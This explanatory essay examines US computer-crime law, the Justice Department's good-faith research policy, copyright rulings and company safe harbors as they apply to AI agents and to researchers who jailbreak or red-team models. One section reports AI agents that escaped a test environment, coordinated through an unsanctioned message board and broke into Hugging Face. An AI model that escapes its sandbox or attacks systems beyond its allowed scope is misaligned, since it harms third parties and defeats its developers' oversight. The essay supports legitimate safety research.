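Under that distinction, the answer depends a good deal on how an agent is built. Some AI agents run the browser in the developer's data center instead of on the user's computer. The developer's machines then contact the website, so the data path described in EFF's brief doesn't apply. Smith left room for such a case by declining to say whether a company could control an agent in a way that amounted to entry.

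The panel did not decide whether Amazon could withhold authorization from an agent a customer had chosen, what counts as a "loss," or whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law. Smith wrote that the opinion applies only to the technology described in the filings, and that the law on AI agents will change as they become more sophisticated. He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

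Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor," welcomed the reversal but stressed that it was narrow and that the panel had not overruled *Power Ventures*. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that courts would now examine exactly what each company does to help its users' agents. If the company crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line," he wrote, it becomes the one accessing the site, and companies would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out where that line is.

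### Where this leaves a researcher who runs the agent

The ruling is most useful to researchers who build tools for other people. Some studies of online platforms ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records the ads or recommendations they see. If the volunteers access the platform themselves, the platform has a weaker CFAA claim against the researcher who wrote the extension. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a separate brief, called the decision a win for independent journalism and research for roughly this reason. EFF says CFAA risk often comes up when it advises developers, including those who only make tools that let others use websites in new ways.

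Smith's reasoning gives less protection to a researcher who personally sends an agent to a website, because it treats the user as the person who accesses the site. Smith worried that Amazon's theory would make users accomplices to Perplexity's crime, but he didn't decide whether the users' own access was authorized. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users instead.

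For public pages, *hiQ* is a strong answer to a CFAA claim. When an agent works inside a researcher's own account, the researcher can argue that Amazon has already let the account holder in and is only restricting how they shop. That looks like the sort of limit that *Van Buren* kept out of the criminal law. Smith's remark that Congress probably didn't mean to expose Comet's users to prosecution should help too. But a company could reply that its rule bars agents from the account altogether, and footnote 8 of *Van Buren* doesn't rule out that reply. If the company writes to the researcher personally to say that their agents may not log in again, *Power Ventures* becomes the closest precedent.

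Disguising the agent doesn't clearly change who has permission to access the site, but it is unlikely to help a researcher in court. A company could use a false user-agent string as evidence that the researcher knew the agent was unwelcome. A researcher testing how a site treats human shoppers may still have a good reason for the disguise, since a site that detects an agent can show it different content.

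### Agents that break in unasked

Comet went to Amazon because its users asked it to, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, according to a summary by the law firm DWT (2026). They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

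The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The law makes that substitution difficult, because the access must be intentional and an agent isn't a person who can commit the offense. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute.

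Some people have compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that accidentally disabled parts of the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted its author, Robert Morris, under the CFAA even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a test environment.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that this defense gets weaker with each incident. The first company to have one could say it didn't know its agents would do this, but after several incidents, he argues, no company can. He is right that developers now know the danger, but a company can know that its agents sometimes escape without intending the next escape. Most people would call that recklessness. His argument is much stronger if a developer reruns a test in the same faulty environment after watching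 agents escape it.

Civil law may suit these cases better than criminal law. Ohm suggested using state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state can allege this kind of carelessness without claiming that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in.

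### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the CFAA through the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill. The bill is separate from the AI AGENT Act that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July.

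A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main provisions. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against this. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

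Roll Call reported that, before the announcement, Hawley had described the bill as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The developer provision that 葉 describes seems to go further, because "should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is easier to prove than recklessness. After the summer of 2026, no leading developer could plausibly say that it didn't know its agents could hack, so most of the argument would be about which precautions are reasonable.

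The bill may not get far. Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his party on AI regulation, and at his hearing on 30 September several other Republicans stressed competition with China. The day before, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding." Bailey also doubts that a special rule for agents would help much, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to treat all technologies alike.

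The word "operator" matters most to independent testers because it could cover a graduate student running an agent as easily as a company running thousands. 葉 mentions no exemption for security research among the provisions. A tester who knows that an agent is likely to attack whatever it can reach, and runs it on a badly isolated network, might then be prosecuted without having intended it to enter anyone's computer.

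## What does the Justice Department's 2022 policy protect, and what risks remain?

On 19 May 2022, almost a year after *Van Buren*, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It also ruled out most prosecutions for breaking a website's terms of service, which probably gives more protection to someone who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account. Neither rule binds anyone outside the department, so a company can still sue the tester or close their account, and a state can still prosecute under its own law.

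### Good faith, condition by condition

The policy, *9-48.000*, is part of the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's rulebook for its own lawyers. It takes its definition of good-faith security research from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the Copyright Office. Researchers must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. They must also use the findings "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

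A tester who suspects that a chatbot leaks one customer's conversations to another could meet these conditions by opening two accounts and trying to read the first account's conversations from the second. Someone who downloads a thousand strangers' chats to prove the same point would have trouble showing that they tried to avoid harm.

Looking for security holes to extort the owner is not good faith, even if the person calls it research. Other requests for money are harder to judge. In *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that the policy may not protect researchers who offer to sell a company the details of a flaw and publish them if it refuses.

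The policy's instruction to prosecutors is fairly weak. They "should decline" a case if the evidence shows good-faith research, but that is the last of eight factors they are to consider. Another factor allows them to treat a "novel or sophisticated technique" as a reason for more deterrence, and many AI red-teaming techniques are new.

The duty to consult may protect researchers more than the definition does. Before bringing any CFAA charge, a prosecutor must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. This partly addresses Kozinski's objection in *Nosal I* to living at the mercy of a local prosecutor, because the prosecutor must hear from specialists before seeking an indictment.

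### Terms of service and cease-and-desist letters

The department made a firmer promise about terms of service. It will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the person entered one that was off limits. It also will not bring a case solely because someone broke an access restriction in the terms of a web service that anyone can join, free or paid, "without human intervention." An ordinary chatbot account fits that description, though less well if the company's staff approved the tester by hand.

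The department also gave up the theory that a user's permission ends automatically when they break a contract. For example, it won't charge someone on that theory for creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* had planned. AI companies that make permission conditional on obeying their terms therefore can't expect federal prosecutors to treat a jailbreak as trespass just because it breaks those terms.

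The policy has exceptions. Prosecutors can still rely on a contract that bars someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, as an employer's policy might. They can also charge a person who is allowed into only their own account and enters someone else's. If a company expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the department will treat any later access as unauthorized. The department's policy doesn't mention automated suspension notices.

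Prosecutors can also use a technical restriction that failed as evidence that the defendant knew they weren't allowed in. Someone who shares Kilovaty's view that a safety filter is a gate could cite this part of the policy, but the filter would still have to close off a separate area of the computer.

### A promise the department can take back

The policy was still in the Justice Manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022, and there is no sign that the Department of Justice has withdrawn it since. The department has marked the 2022 press release announcing the policy as archived, with a warning that the information may be outdated, but that label does not apply to the policy itself.

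The Justice Department could change the policy without asking Congress. The policy ends with a statement that it is only guidance for government lawyers and creates no rights enforceable in court. If prosecutors violate the policy by charging a researcher, the researcher can't get the case dismissed on that ground.

EFF called the policy "a good start" on the day the department announced it, but wanted Congress or the courts to change the law itself. It objected that the department, like the Supreme Court, had not made defeating a technological restriction a requirement for liability. It also worried that the word "solely" might exclude a researcher who reports a flaw so that the company can fix it, but also collects a payment or gives a talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

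That worry seems a little overdone, because the department's own example of bad faith is extortion, which is very different from giving a conference talk. EFF's complaint about cease-and-desist letters is stronger. EFF said that Facebook and LinkedIn had sent them to researchers and journalists whose access they disliked, and that a private company shouldn't be able to turn a critic into a potential federal criminal. A researcher who continues after receiving such a letter can ask for leniency as a good-faith researcher only if the work counts as security research.

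The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that it is unclear how much the policy changed in practice. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the announcement that the department "has never been interested in prosecuting" good-faith security research. If that is true, the policy mostly put an existing practice in writing.

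### Is biased output a security flaw?

A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages clearly has a security flaw. Ranking job applicants lower because of their race may do more harm, but it involves no security breach. Dangerous output is harder to classify. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent could call the weakness in its safeguards a "vulnerability." The policy's definition also mentions safety, but only when describing how a researcher uses the findings. The purpose of the access must still be to study a "security flaw or vulnerability."

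HackerOne, which runs programs that let businesses pay people for reporting flaws, asked the department to close this gap. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) sought protection for testing AI systems for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. The department was sympathetic. The day before the request, the head of its computer-crime section had written to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. Later in 2024, the department was revising its guidance on vulnerability disclosure to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*.

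The Justice Department left its charging policy unchanged. In October 2025, HackerOne told the White House science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that people who test AI systems for harms other than security flaws still faced legal risk.

The gap is narrower than HackerOne suggests. Someone who tests a public chatbot for bias through an ordinary account doesn't need the good-faith exemption, because the department has promised not to prosecute people just for breaching a company's terms of service. They do need it if they get past a technical boundary, perhaps to copy a hidden system prompt, or keep going after the company has told them in writing to stop.

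### What researchers worry about most

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands. The researchers mentioned contract law more often than prosecution or any other legal risk, because their work often involves breaking the terms of the systems they study. The CFAA came next, followed by copyright law's ban on getting around digital locks, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

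Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret for fear of the legal consequences, which leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researchers targets for theft or bribery. One said a stranger had offered "life-changing money" for their collection of undisclosed flaws and their silence. The researcher declined but admitted considering it.

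The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure what share of researchers give up or how often companies carry out their threats. Some participants carried on anyway, and one lawyer said that just appearing on a client's behalf often made a company back down. But the interviews do show that much of the fear remains despite a promise from federal prosecutors, because even a baseless threat from a company can take up months of a researcher's time.

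### Contracts, bans and California law

A company that sues for breach of contract doesn't have to prove unauthorized access. LinkedIn beat hiQ this way, even though hiQ had the stronger argument under the CFAA. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of late 2024, AI developers were suspending accounts rather than suing.

A company can ban a researcher's account at almost no expense and without going to court. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that the risk of losing an account may be enough to deter people from testing, because they depend on the same accounts for other AI research.

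State law is a separate risk, since every state has its own computer-crime statute and EFF considers some of them broader than the CFAA. California's matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a person can violate section 502 of the state's penal code by knowingly accessing a computer and then taking, copying or using data without permission, even if the access itself was authorized.

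*Van Buren* interpreted the CFAA's phrase "exceeds authorized access," so it doesn't control California Penal Code section 502, which forbids taking data without permission. A company could argue that testers have permission to take only the data its terms allow. Section 502 also lets the computer's owner sue over any damage or loss, without the CFAA's $5,000 minimum.

### The copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. An exemption already covered good-faith security research, and in the 2024 round AI researchers and their allies asked for another to cover research on bias and other harmful output. They said that account requirements, rate limits and safety filters hindered their work.

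Trade groups opposed the request, arguing that the researchers had not identified any digital lock they needed to break and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms. One of their lawyers pointed out that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations."

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, largely agreed. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended against an exemption because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own online systems and section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the research.

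The researchers did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office interpreted the law in a way that helps them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office thinks that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban or getting around a rate limit does not alone violate section 1201. A tester can quote that to a company that threatens to sue under section 1201, though a court could still disagree. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, because the existing exemption covers security research. The Office was interpreting only the DMCA, so opening a new account after a ban can still create legal risk under the CFAA.

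### What companies have promised

A company can remove much of the risk on its own systems by giving permission. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2024, MIT PhD student Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed rules for disclosing flaws. They also proposed protection against account suspensions, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or by offering a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

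Several companies already protected traditional security research. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrass either company have little assurance of protection.

Progress since then has been slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), found that few companies offered concrete protection for good-faith safety research. A year later, the largest developers still kept tight control over testing, Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and asked researchers not to reveal a flaw without notifying the company.

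HackerOne's framework, released in January 2026, is broader. A company that adopts its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report good-faith AI researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them from terms that would interfere with the research and, if someone else sues, will confirm on request that their work was in good faith. The definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's, but it leaves out "solely" and adds "unintended outcome" to the things a researcher may look for, which easily covers biased output.

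Because liability under the CFAA depends on the owner's permission, this kind of promise protects a tester more than the federal policy does. It is still voluntary, and it covers only a company's own systems and research reported to the company while its program is active. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies, explains that adopting the statement doesn't change which products are open to testing, so a company can display the badge while excluding its main model. The statement also doesn't mention account suspensions, which are the penalty companies actually use and the subject of half of Longpre's proposal.

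### What legislators have done

State legislatures have not yet addressed the problem. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. They create no liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

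Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, argues that a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk gives a developer one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests from people who use its model to test other software. Disclose.io presents this as an inference. The effect would be hard to measure because developers refused many such requests before the bills existed. The bills also set very high thresholds, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

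Connecticut's law has the most useful wording, because it defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorization. A test that the system's owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, but the developer can still block it. Latvia may go further. In July 2026, its defense ministry published a draft law that would give researchers express permission to probe the systems of regulated organizations, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

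### Would a safe harbor protect bad actors?

A request for bomb-making instructions can look the same whether it comes from a researcher or a bomber, and anyone a company catches can claim to be a researcher. The law firm Foley & Lardner warned that the 2022 policy might bring businesses more malicious visitors as well as more honest ones. In the copyright proceeding, a software trade group objected that the proposed exemption had no clear limits.

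HackerOne replies that a written policy also makes clear what remains forbidden, such as extortion or copying large amounts of data. One researcher interviewed by Pisaniello and colleagues said that real adversaries don't stop because the terms of service tell them to. These are good answers for lawsuits, because a company deciding whether to sue can look at what the person did with the results. They work less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone extracting weapons instructions has to decide quickly and can't wait to find out whether they publish a paper. For the most dangerous subjects, approving researchers in advance seems better, even though it favors people with university backing.

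An independent tester who runs an AI agent carelessly could have good intentions and still fail the Justice Department's requirement to design the work to avoid harm. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) blame the break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian government health website on this kind of carelessness by AI developers that tested their systems on internet-connected machines without basic precautions. Most of the incidents went unnoticed until long afterward because the developers monitored their tests poorly.
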